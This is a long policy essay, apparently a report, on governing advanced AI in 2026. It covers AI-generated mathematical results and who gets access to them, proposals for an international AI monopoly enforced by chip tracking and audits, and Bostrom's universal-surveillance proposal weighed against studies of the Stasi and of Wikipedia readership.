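The same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) overturned two similar assumptions. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that the time needed for a list of *n* numbers must grow roughly as *n*², but the new method reduces the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two academics simplified and strengthened it.

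These results do not yet save useful amounts of time in practice. For a list of a million numbers, reducing the exponent to 1.9992 saves about 1 per cent of the steps, and the new method's overheads could easily outweigh that. The results matter for theory, because researchers had used the old assumptions to argue that many other problems had no fast solution. For example, one paper that Alman and Vassilevska Williams cite shows that a standard way of comparing tree-shaped data must take roughly cubic time unless somebody finds a faster method for shortest routes. Now that somebody has, the argument no longer rules out a faster comparison, and whether one exists is a new question that anyone can work on.

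Outside researchers built on the published proofs and posted simpler refutations within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). They did not have to trust OpenAI, because it had also published a version of its proof that a computer could check. In October, OpenAI published a faster method for matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing. Outside researchers have since proved the result again themselves, according to Maier in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026).

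This is strong evidence that publishing results can preserve much of the scientific gain. Other people were improving the work within a week, whereas the wartime secrecy orders held back later inventions for several years. But theoretical computer science is an unusually favourable case, because readers can check a proof from the text alone, without a laboratory. If a withheld model designed a new battery material, outsiders would have to make and test it, and they might want to ask the model for many variations if the first one failed.

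### Who gets to ask the questions

Sharing results also leaves the choice of questions to whoever holds the model. The companies had good reason to choose famous problems, which bring publicity and show what a model can do. A biologist with an obscure question about one beetle species could read all the resulting papers and find nothing that helps answer it.

Companies can reduce this problem by working on many questions at once. OpenAI, for example, released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October. But a company does not know which questions would matter most to people in other fields. Outsiders may also learn little about where a model failed, since companies have less reason to publish failed attempts.

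Academics who got early access to such work seem to have got it mostly by collaborating with a company. Alman and Vassilevska Williams saw Anthropic's proof before their colleagues did. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of agents, running on an internal version of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4, that proved one case of a conjecture in number theory. None of Project Glasswing's eleven launch partners was a university, although academics got to test Mythos Preview on two new measures of hacking ability.

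Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. This is only weak evidence of harm from unequal access. Wider access might help these researchers compete with people inside the companies, but it would not remove their more basic worry that AI can now do much of the work they trained for.

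For many everyday uses, published results cannot replace access to a model. Everyone can read a proof, but a hospital that wants to find flaws in its own software needs somebody to run a model on that software. The same is true of analyzing a company's accounts or a patient's records. Withholding a model while publishing its discoveries would therefore harm science less than it would harm the rest of the economy.

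Some scientific results are dangerous in themselves. In December Anthropic announced a ban on any customer using Claude to research ways of breaking encryption, which protects bank payments and private messages. Martin writes that the ban followed reports that the National Security Agency had put pressure on AI companies after they disclosed discoveries that weakened some existing systems. A policy of publishing results would not remove the danger in such a case, because the published method could be enough for an attack. Somebody would still have to decide which discoveries to keep secret and for how long.

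Competition eased several of these problems in 2026. OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to let EU institutions use Mythos, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic and OpenAI also reached the 3-SAT result within weeks of each other, so neither could have kept it from the world for long. Ordinary customers could buy models only months behind the best unreleased ones. An authority with no rivals could adopt all of these practices, but it would have much less reason to, and if it kept a discovery secret, outsiders might not know to ask for it.

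## Proposals for one international AI project, enforced by tracking chips

When Anthropic withheld Mythos, nothing stopped OpenAI from selling a model that was nearly as good. Several proposals would prevent this by giving one international project the sole right to train the most advanced AI. They would enforce the rule mainly by tracking AI chips, the specialised processors that large training runs need in great numbers. These chips are expensive and come from only a few manufacturers, so at first the rule would hardly affect anyone outside the industry. But developers need fewer chips each year to reach the same capability, so inspectors would have to check owners with fewer and fewer chips.

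### Three designs for a single project

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest version of a single international AI project. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) discusses an "International Monopoly" as one of several ways to govern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes part of society quickly and irreversibly. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) presents the most concrete plan, "Intelsat for AGI".

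| | MAGIC | International Monopoly | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains the most advanced AI | Scientists in one secure facility | An international body | One or more companies under contract |
| What others may not do | Train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Build transformative AI without the body | Train with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without permission |
| What stays open to others | Narrow AI, such as systems that read medical scans | Possibly code and data analysis | Smaller models, and larger ones under supervision |
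| Who decides | Member countries, with no voting rule yet | Not specified | Member countries, according to their investment |

MAGIC's scientists would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them predictable. They would move on to stronger ones only after proving the earlier ones safe. They would also accept background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and promise not to do similar work after they left. All member countries would share the project's discoveries.

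Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that many groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than one facility, so they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, though this would be less secure. They also acknowledge that recruiting from every member country would make secrets harder to keep, and they worry that the project's own discoveries could leak. If its scientists found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, someone outside could apply the method to the largest models available. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss whether governments would agree to the plan.

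The International Monopoly proposal is only an outline. An international body would control something that every developer needs, most likely the supply of advanced chips. If big players such as the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, their lead might discourage rivals from trying to compete. But Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a rival could cheat, a group of countries could capture the body, and poorer countries would hesitate to trust it. The proposal is also modelled on the 1946 atomic plan, which failed. They suggest several safeguards, including putting the data centres where any major power could bomb them. They consider a club of AI powers, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the most feasible international arrangement.

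Forethought's plan borrows from Intelsat, the organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four important to chip-making (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would own 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that obey the training limit would share 10 per cent, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

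Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

The two-thirds rule would restrain the United States more if companies' shares, which carry no vote, still count towards the total. The United States would then need almost all of the other founders' 15 per cent to reach two-thirds. If the shares do not count, and companies buy the whole 23 per cent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could reach two-thirds alone. The only check would then be the requirement that six of the nine founders consent, which Forethought's draft treaty omits.

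Countries outside the project could remain "in good standing" by keeping to the training limit and not attacking members. They could then buy restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products and receive some of the profits. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. The draft treaty lists the right to buy frontier chips as a benefit for members only, so even outside countries in good standing would depend heavily on the project's models.

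Forethought expects this project to be more bureaucratic than a purely American one and harder to secure, because more countries would take part. Compared with regulated private companies, it might innovate less and concentrate more power. Leaving China out of the founding group could lead to a race or a conflict, and Forethought concedes that such a small group is unjust to most of the world's population. The project would also pay for training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, which would bring AGI sooner. Forethought accepts this because a project with a large lead could stop at dangerous moments without being overtaken. MAGIC would have the same exclusive right to develop advanced AI but would use it to slow development from the start.

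### Would a monopoly need less monitoring?

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a monopoly needs less invasive monitoring than a system of limits on many developers, because inspectors would only have to find forbidden data centres, not judge what each one was for. The 1946 atomic plan took the same approach to uranium plants.

This argument works only if a large cluster of chips outside the project is suspicious in itself. Companies use the same chips to train new models and to run existing ones for their customers. MAGIC would allow narrow AI, and Intelsat for AGI would allow any training run below its limit, so an inspector who found 50,000 chips in a bank's data centre would still have to work out what the bank was using them for. The International Monopoly comes closer to solving this, because the body would hold the large computing resources itself. But then every business that needed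 a lot of computing power for AI would have to get it from the monopoly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also make an exception in a footnote for the case, which they consider likely, that even modest AI lets people develop powerful biological weapons. In that case, a monopoly on the best AI is not enough and some form of global verification becomes necessary.

For hacking, the world may already be in a similar position, because people can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese model that matched Mythos 5. A monopoly could stop the training of better models, but it could not recall the copies already downloaded. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so an authority that wanted to prevent misuse of Kimi would have to check what people do with much smaller computers. That is the intrusive monitoring that a monopoly was supposed to avoid. The claim of Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore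 seems right for capabilities that nobody outside the project has yet, but it is much weaker for dangerous capabilities that have already spread.

### How chip tracking would work

Treaty drafts for limiting AI training go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of enforcement. Its draft would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP for everyone, at least until researchers know how to make much stronger AI safe. A single international project could use the same methods to enforce its exclusive right.

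Enforcement would start with a register of existing chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and place it in a declared facility. (The H100 is a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The register would record the location, type and serial number of each chip, and countries would update it at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were.

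Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find because of its size and electricity use, and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. MAGIC relies partly on cloud-computing companies, which already measure how much computing each customer uses, but these companies can't report on a developer that uses its own chips.

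Inspectors would then follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Countries would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that a basic register could begin with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Each company that handled a chip would sign for it, and the last holder would be responsible if the chip disappeared.

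Data centres would also have to report what they were doing. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only training methods from an agreed list. Belfield describes a less intrusive check, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips and learns nothing about the content of their work. If a chip does not return a solution in time, it may be in use for an unreported training run.

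Inspections would have to be intrusive at first because current chips cannot reliably report their own use. Scher and colleagues expect tamper-resistant features to take another two to five years to develop, and until then inspectors would need continuing physical access. Inspectors could also make surprise visits to undeclared sites. The council approving those visits would initially be the United States and China, acting by consensus, which appears to let either country block an inspection of itself. In 1946, Baruch wanted to abolish the veto to prevent a similar problem.

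Private owners could keep up to the equivalent of 16 H100s without monitoring. On the website of their book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest a cap of about eight. They admit that a low limit would hold back some interesting projects. But few individuals own nearly that many chips. Belfield cites an estimate that fewer than 1 in 400,000 computer chips are among the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors would at first deal mostly with data centres and manufacturers.

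Violations are harder to catch when the limit is lower. About 320 H100s, costing about $10 million, could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three months at 40 per cent of their top speed. Intelsat's limit is a thousand times higher, so breaking it in the same time would take about 320,000 chips, which would be very hard to hide.

Belfield thinks random audits would probably be enough to catch missing chips, because a large training run needs so many chips. If a company has 10,000 registered chips and has secretly moved 320 of them, an auditor who looks for 100 of the registered chips at random has about a 96 per cent chance of discovering that at least one is missing.

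### What chip export controls have shown

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which provides some evidence of how well governments can control them. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that most assessments found fairly little smuggling. But in 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and similar chips, some labeled with the name of a fictitious company.

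The smuggling estimate has a very wide range, but even its lower end would be a serious problem for a monopoly with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand smuggled H100s would be enough for about 30 simultaneous secret training runs of three months each. Export controls can tolerate such a leak because they are meant to slow a rival's whole industry, but an authority trying to prevent every forbidden run could not tolerate it.

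The age of chips also affects the two policies differently. Belfield points out that stockpiling chips does a company little good, because new generations make the old ones uncompetitive within a few years. That helps a government trying to stay ahead of a rival. But old chips become more dangerous over time for an authority trying to keep a certain capability from everyone, because better algorithms let them do more.

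Location checks could make smuggling harder. A server sends the chip a coded message and times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves less, because the network may be congested. A chip diverted from Europe to China would reply tens of milliseconds late, not a few microseconds as Belfield says, and this longer delay makes the method more practical.

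In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed location software that customers could choose to install, but smugglers are unlikely to install it. Scher and colleagues note that owners could refuse to update their chips' built-in software, so a mandatory check would work best on new chips that cannot run without it. Such a check would do little about the millions of chips already in use.

The effect on Chinese AI is harder to judge. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 in hacking in about five months. The gap is modest after four years of chip export controls, but nobody knows how large it would have been without them. A shortage of chips may also limit how many customers Chinese companies can serve more than it limits the quality of their best models.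 The policy has also changed over time. In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which is better than the H100, to approved Chinese customers.

Belfield also warned that export controls encourage a country to make its own chips and to find algorithms that need less compute. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but export controls may not be the reason, since developers everywhere want cheaper training. If the controls did contribute, they would have made a monopoly harder to enforce, because efficient algorithms make chip tracking less effective.

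### Fewer chips every year

Someone with eight H100s, few enough to escape monitoring under either cap, would need about ten years to reach MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Each chip can perform 989 × 10¹² operations a second, so at 40 per cent use the eight together perform about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and would reach the limit in about 3.2 × 10⁸ seconds. On the same assumptions, 16 H100s would take five years. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 could do it in two, because they assume slightly higher use and a less precise number format that runs twice as fast.

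Ten years is too long to be useful, but algorithms and training data keep improving, so each year a developer needs less compute to reach the same capability. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold improvement a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar result from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, where the compute needed halved every 8.4 months. After three years of threefold annual improvement, the eight chips would need 10 ÷ 3³ years, or about four and a half months.

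Recent estimates are often higher. In February 2026 Anson Ho wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that his best guess was about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, measured 16-fold to 60-fold improvements between 2023 and 2025 and forecast about twentyfold in the following year. The table shows how long eight H100s would need to match what 10²⁴ FLOP can produce today.

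| Improvement per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 years | 2.5 years | 15 months |
| Threefold | 3.3 years | 13 months | 4.5 months |
| Tenfold | 1 year | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| Twentyfold | 6 months | 9 days | 11 hours |
| Fiftyfold | 10 weeks | 35 hours | 42 minutes |

As these times fell, inspectors would have to watch smaller owners. To stop anyone from reaching within a year the capability that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train, they would currently need to track clusters of about 80 H100s. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, that number would drop to about three H100s after three years. If it fell tenfold each year, the number would drop to eight after one year, less than one after two, and about a twelfth of one after three. A high-end gaming card has very roughly a fifth of an H100's speed, so the authority would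 then need to monitor how people used their gaming computers.

Random audits would become less useful too. After three years of threefold annual progress, the company in the earlier example would need to hide 12 chips instead of 320, and the auditor's chance of noticing would drop from 96 to about 11 per cent.

A small owner would probably benefit less than the higher rates suggest. Ho attributes much of the measured progress to better training data, some of which comes from the answers of stronger models, and a monopoly could make those answers harder to get. Some improvements also save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, and gaming cards have too little memory to train large models easily. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Lower estimates are still common. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a two- to sixfold range, and *The Price of Progress*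 (2025) estimates about threefold, based on the falling cost of using open models. But even twofold progress a year would cut the ten years to 15 months within three years.

MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP dates from 2023. A model trained with that much compute then, about a twentieth of the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used for GPT-4, was not dangerous enough to justify monitoring people's computers. The authority would need to monitor small owners only if the capabilities within their reach were really dangerous, but the same compute now trains a much better model. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time, which would bring more owners under inspection with each reduction. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

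Scher and colleagues would try to stop the erosion by banning research into better AI algorithms. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they consider it morally undesirable to try. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This would avoid monitoring the public but put AI researchers under something like the scrutiny that nuclear scientists faced in the 1940s. The ban would also be a direct loss to science. Scher and colleagues hope it would do negligible damage outside AI, but expect that it might have to be fairly broad within the field.

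A monopoly would also keep doing AI research, and it might find ways to train models with less computing power. If such a method leaked, unmonitored chips would become more dangerous, so the project would have to keep some of its most useful discoveries secret.

The rules would also need to last for a long time. Finke examined eight earlier treaties and found that none had specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. For a limit on AI training, he recommends a term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out when countries could safely relax the limit. Members could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. One possible condition for relaxing the limit is the creation of a single global AI project. Finke thinks this would be easy to verify, but doubts that countries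 would want to create a body that might become powerful compared with any of them. If the condition required a particular country to join, that country could also keep the limit in force by staying out.

A fixed limit on compute could become too loose within five years. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a training run that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take only about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in five years. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could complete that run in three days, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would not require anyone to report it, because reporting starts at 10²² FLOP. To keep such a run above the reporting threshold for the full five years, the research ban would have to hold efficiency gains below about 2.5-fold a year.

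## Bostrom's proposal for universal monitoring and the measured costs of surveillance

Chip tracking can control AI only while dangerous models need many chips. If one gaming computer were enough, or if somebody invented a weapon that needed no special equipment, an authority would have to watch people instead of data centres. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), describes the extreme version of this surveillance, in which everyone wears a camera and software looks for signs of an attack. Bostrom does not go so far as to say that governments should build it.

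Researchers have measured harm from surveillance in East Germany and among Wikipedia readers. The harm seems real, but the surveillance in both cases was secret and broad, so the findings are an imperfect guide to the effects of an openly announced rule about one technology.

### Bombs made of glass and metal

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

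Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Real nuclear bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but Bostrom imagines that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could ask other physicists to keep quiet, but he would have to tell them why. A government could close the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would work out the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some, and meanwhile extortionists and people with grudges would be destroying cities. Giving one body the sole legal right to hold such bombs would achieve very little, because there would be no mine or enrichment plant to guard.

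Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as 15 per cent of humanity dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

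Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which would be over 8,000 people today. Reducing their number would help little. If the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, then 8,000 willing attackers would give a chance of devastation of log₁₀(8,000) ÷ 4, or about 98 per cent. Halving their number to 4,000 would lower it only to 90 per cent.

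Monitoring individuals is much less useful against some other dangers. If a new weapon gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first, the danger comes from states, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic policing could even make it worse.

### A camera around every neck

In Bostrom's illustration, everyone wears a device around the neck that he calls a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name. Its cameras and microphones upload encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, as they do in most buildings and cars. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation.

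Bostrom writes that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. That figure is a hypothetical threshold, not an estimate of the actual cost. At that price, covering the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost about $1.1 trillion, which was slightly more than 1 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates but less than 1 per cent after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. He expects savings from reduced ordinary crime to more than cover the cost.

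Paying human reviewers could use up much of that money. If the software wrongly flagged each of 8 billion people once a week, and an officer needed five minutes to dismiss each alarm, the system would need about 20 million full-time officers. Better software would reduce the number, but almost every alarm would still concern an innocent person. In one variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens watch each anonymised clip, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of them think it needs investigation. This would protect people from a biased officer but require a hundred times as many viewings.

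Under universal monitoring, unlike exclusive control, people could keep using the technology as long as they did not prepare an attack. Bostrom argues that monitoring, together with effective global governance, would make continued research safe against most such dangers. But one unmonitored country could be enough for a disaster, so other states would have to compel any country that refused, even if its reason was to protect its citizens' privacy. Monitoring might therefore require a single worldwide authority even if controlling the technology did not.

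Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that it gives one reason to favour more surveillance and stronger global governance, but offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. He suggests much smaller first steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories and stricter customer checks by biotechnology suppliers.

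Bostrom also considers building a monitoring system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because it would take many years to build and a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. He accepts that this could make oppression more likely but writes that the added risk might be worth taking.

### When AI would require watching individuals

Advanced AI would belong in this class only if one person or a small group could get a model without permission, run it on ordinary equipment, and use it to cause mass destruction with only common materials. Defences would also have to arrive too late. If any of these conditions failed, a narrower control might be enough. For example, if a model could design a pathogen but its user still had to order DNA, a government could watch the suppliers. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers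 would not need their own machines.

A weapon could destroy civilisation even if it were not easy for everybody to make. Bostrom imagines one that takes five semi-skilled people a year. Civilisation would probably fall within a few years if the weapon were a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, but most cities would probably survive if it were a small nuclear bomb. An AI model that only reduced the work to that level could therefore be enough to bring down civilisation if the weapon were biological, though not if it were less destructive.

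The usual reply is that training the most dangerous models still takes large facilities, so an authority can monitor those instead of everyone. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligent machines in a different class of problem, where a few powerful developers have reasons to risk everyone's safety and the remedy is coordination between them.

This reply does not cover models that people can already download, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Kimi seems far from meeting all the conditions. It can break into a small simulated network, but that is not close to being able to kill 15 per cent of humanity, and defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws. The case for watching individuals, or at least everyone with laboratory equipment, would be much stronger if a downloadable model could guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus.

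### Informers and incomes in East Germany

In the 1980s, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, who secretly reported on their friends, neighbours and colleagues. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) estimated how this surveillance affected people after Germany reunified in 1990.

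Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring East German counties on opposite sides of district borders. The central government made nearly all policy, but the Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how closely to watch their territory. Comparing heavily and lightly watched places directly would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where the economy was stronger or the opposition larger. The study also predicts each county's share of informers from the average in the rest of its district, which removes differences caused by conditions in that county alone. The main results come from a survey that has followed the same East Germans since June 1990. The study assigns them to the county where they lived before the Berlin Wall fell.

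In the average county, about 38 of every 10,000 residents were informers who did the actual spying. The table shows the effect of having about 14 more of these informers per 10,000 residents, which is one standard deviation. The ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | −0.10 standard deviations | −0.16 to −0.03 |
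| Chance of intending to vote | −4.5 percentage points | −8.7 to −0.3 |
| Share of time unemployed | +1.4 points | +0.4 to +2.4 |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | −1.6 points | −3.0 to −0.2 |
| Years of education | −0.28 | −0.46 to −0.10 |
| Monthly income of people in work | −5.4 per cent (about €84) | −8.9 to −1.9 |

Less education can account for roughly half of the lost income. The regime kept some suspected opponents out of university, but the loss of education was at least as large among people young enough to study after 1990. Lichter and colleagues therefore suspect that distrust discouraged people from pursuing education. The effects were smaller for people born from 1974 onwards, who had spent only part of their childhood under the regime.

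These are large effects for 14 extra informers per 10,000 people, and they depend heavily on the method. Across all counties, people from more heavily watched places trusted strangers slightly more. The relationship turns negative only in the comparison of neighbours across district borders. That is probably the better comparison, but it relies on the choices of 14 district offices. Under two stricter statistical tests, the self-employment result is no longer significant even at the 10 per cent level.

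Lichter and colleagues also calculate that the Stasi could explain up to about half of the economic gap between East and West Germany. This estimate is much less reliable, because it requires guessing what would have happened in a county without informers, and every county in the data had some. The evidence on innovation is also weak. An earlier version of the study, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance*, reported fewer patents per person where there were more spies, but the main results of the 2019 version do not include patents.

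### Wikipedia after the 2013 disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, about internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined whether fewer people then read 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. The articles matched the terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Reading them was still legal, so a drop in readers would suggest that people were censoring themselves.

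Penney compared the level and trend of monthly views before and after the disclosures, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views immediately dropped by more than 30 per cent. Without the article on Hamas, which attracted many readers during two wars in Gaza, the drop was just under 25 per cent. Views of the remaining articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month before the disclosures and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

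Much of the immediate drop had little to do with terrorism, since views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15 per cent in the same month, leaving about 10 percentage points to explain. Penney also compared the 30 most sensitive articles with articles about domestic security, which readers should be less afraid to view. The sensitive articles lost 26 per cent of their views and the domestic security articles lost 19 per cent, although the second drop was not statistically significant. Correcting for the tendency of one month's views to resemble the next month's changed the losses to 25 and 7 per cent.

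The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, which would exaggerate the later fall. Some people probably stopped reading lawful material, but the number is very uncertain. Penney cites a study by Marthews and Tucker that found a 5 per cent fall in Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms.

Even a small chilling effect would matter for AI. A biologist who avoids asking a monitored model about a pathogen loses some of the model's benefit, and a count of refused requests would miss this loss because the biologist never made a request.

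### Would a rule about AI do the same harm?

The Stasi looked for political disloyalty, a crime with no clear limits, and used people's friends to find it. It could ruin careers without a trial, and the regime often punished relatives too. A published limit on training runs, with a court to hear appeals, would give most people little reason to distrust their neighbours. If inspectors visited only data centres, the social harm would probably be closer to that of nuclear inspection.

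Lichter and colleagues think their findings about trust between people matter less for electronic surveillance, which does not need informers. They expect electronic surveillance could still damage trust in institutions, and that the effects might differ in a democracy.

AI surveillance may even help part of the economy. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, studied purchases of facial-recognition AI by local governments in China. Officials bought more after unrest, and places that had bought more later had less unrest. The companies that won the contracts later developed more software, including products for commercial customers. The study measured protests and the companies' innovation, not the trust or incomes of the people under surveillance, so it does not contradict the German results. It does suggest that AI surveillance can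 suppress dissent, which makes the danger of abuse more serious.

Penney's study would be the closest comparison if the authority also monitored what people ask an AI model, because their questions can reveal illnesses, political opinions and business plans. Being open about the monitoring would not necessarily solve the problem, since Wikipedia's readers changed their behaviour after they learned about the surveillance. A precise rule about what the monitor looks for and how long it keeps records might reassure users, but neither study tested that.

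The Stasi comparison fits the freedom tag better than it fits a narrow AI rule, because the tag would record almost everything a person did, even if its official purpose were just as narrow. The German study compares people under more surveillance with people under less, so it can't predict what would happen if a government watched everyone equally. The harm could be smaller, because nobody would have to wonder which friend was an informer, or larger, because there would be nowhere to speak privately.

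### Who controls the monitor

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the danger is growing. He has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He also worries that extreme and unlikely cases lead to bad policy. Bostrom could correctly answer that a sudden discovery would not appear in past trends, but this does not justify much spending or intrusion without some reason to think the discovery is likely. Universal monitoring would cost money and intrude on people every year, even if the black ball never came.

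Abuse by the people in charge is the more serious objection. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines a camera in every home, which the police may turn on only with a warrant. The police might obey the law for many years, but the system would be hard to dismantle and would tempt any later government that panicked or wanted to crush its opponents. Bostrom adds that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

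One of his replies is "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must agree before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information needed for a decision. Suppose three bodies must approve each search, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a politically motivated one. If they decide independently, the chance that all three approve it is 0.1 per cent. If one party appoints all three, the chance could be close to 10 per cent. The safeguard should therefore work well against a corrupt officer, but much less well against a government that has taken over the bodies meant to check it.

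Bostrom also argues that a careful surveillance system built in calm times might prevent a harsher one built in a crisis. He thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. But a government that already had the cameras could expand their use within days of an attack, while one without them would need years. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

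The choice depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose monitoring cut the chance of devastation this century from 5 to 1 per cent but raised the chance of a lasting worldwide dictatorship from 2 to 8 per cent. Anyone who thinks such a dictatorship would be more than two-thirds as bad as devastation would then expect monitoring to do more harm than good. Surveillance might also make some people more willing to attack the society that watches them, which would reduce the benefit.

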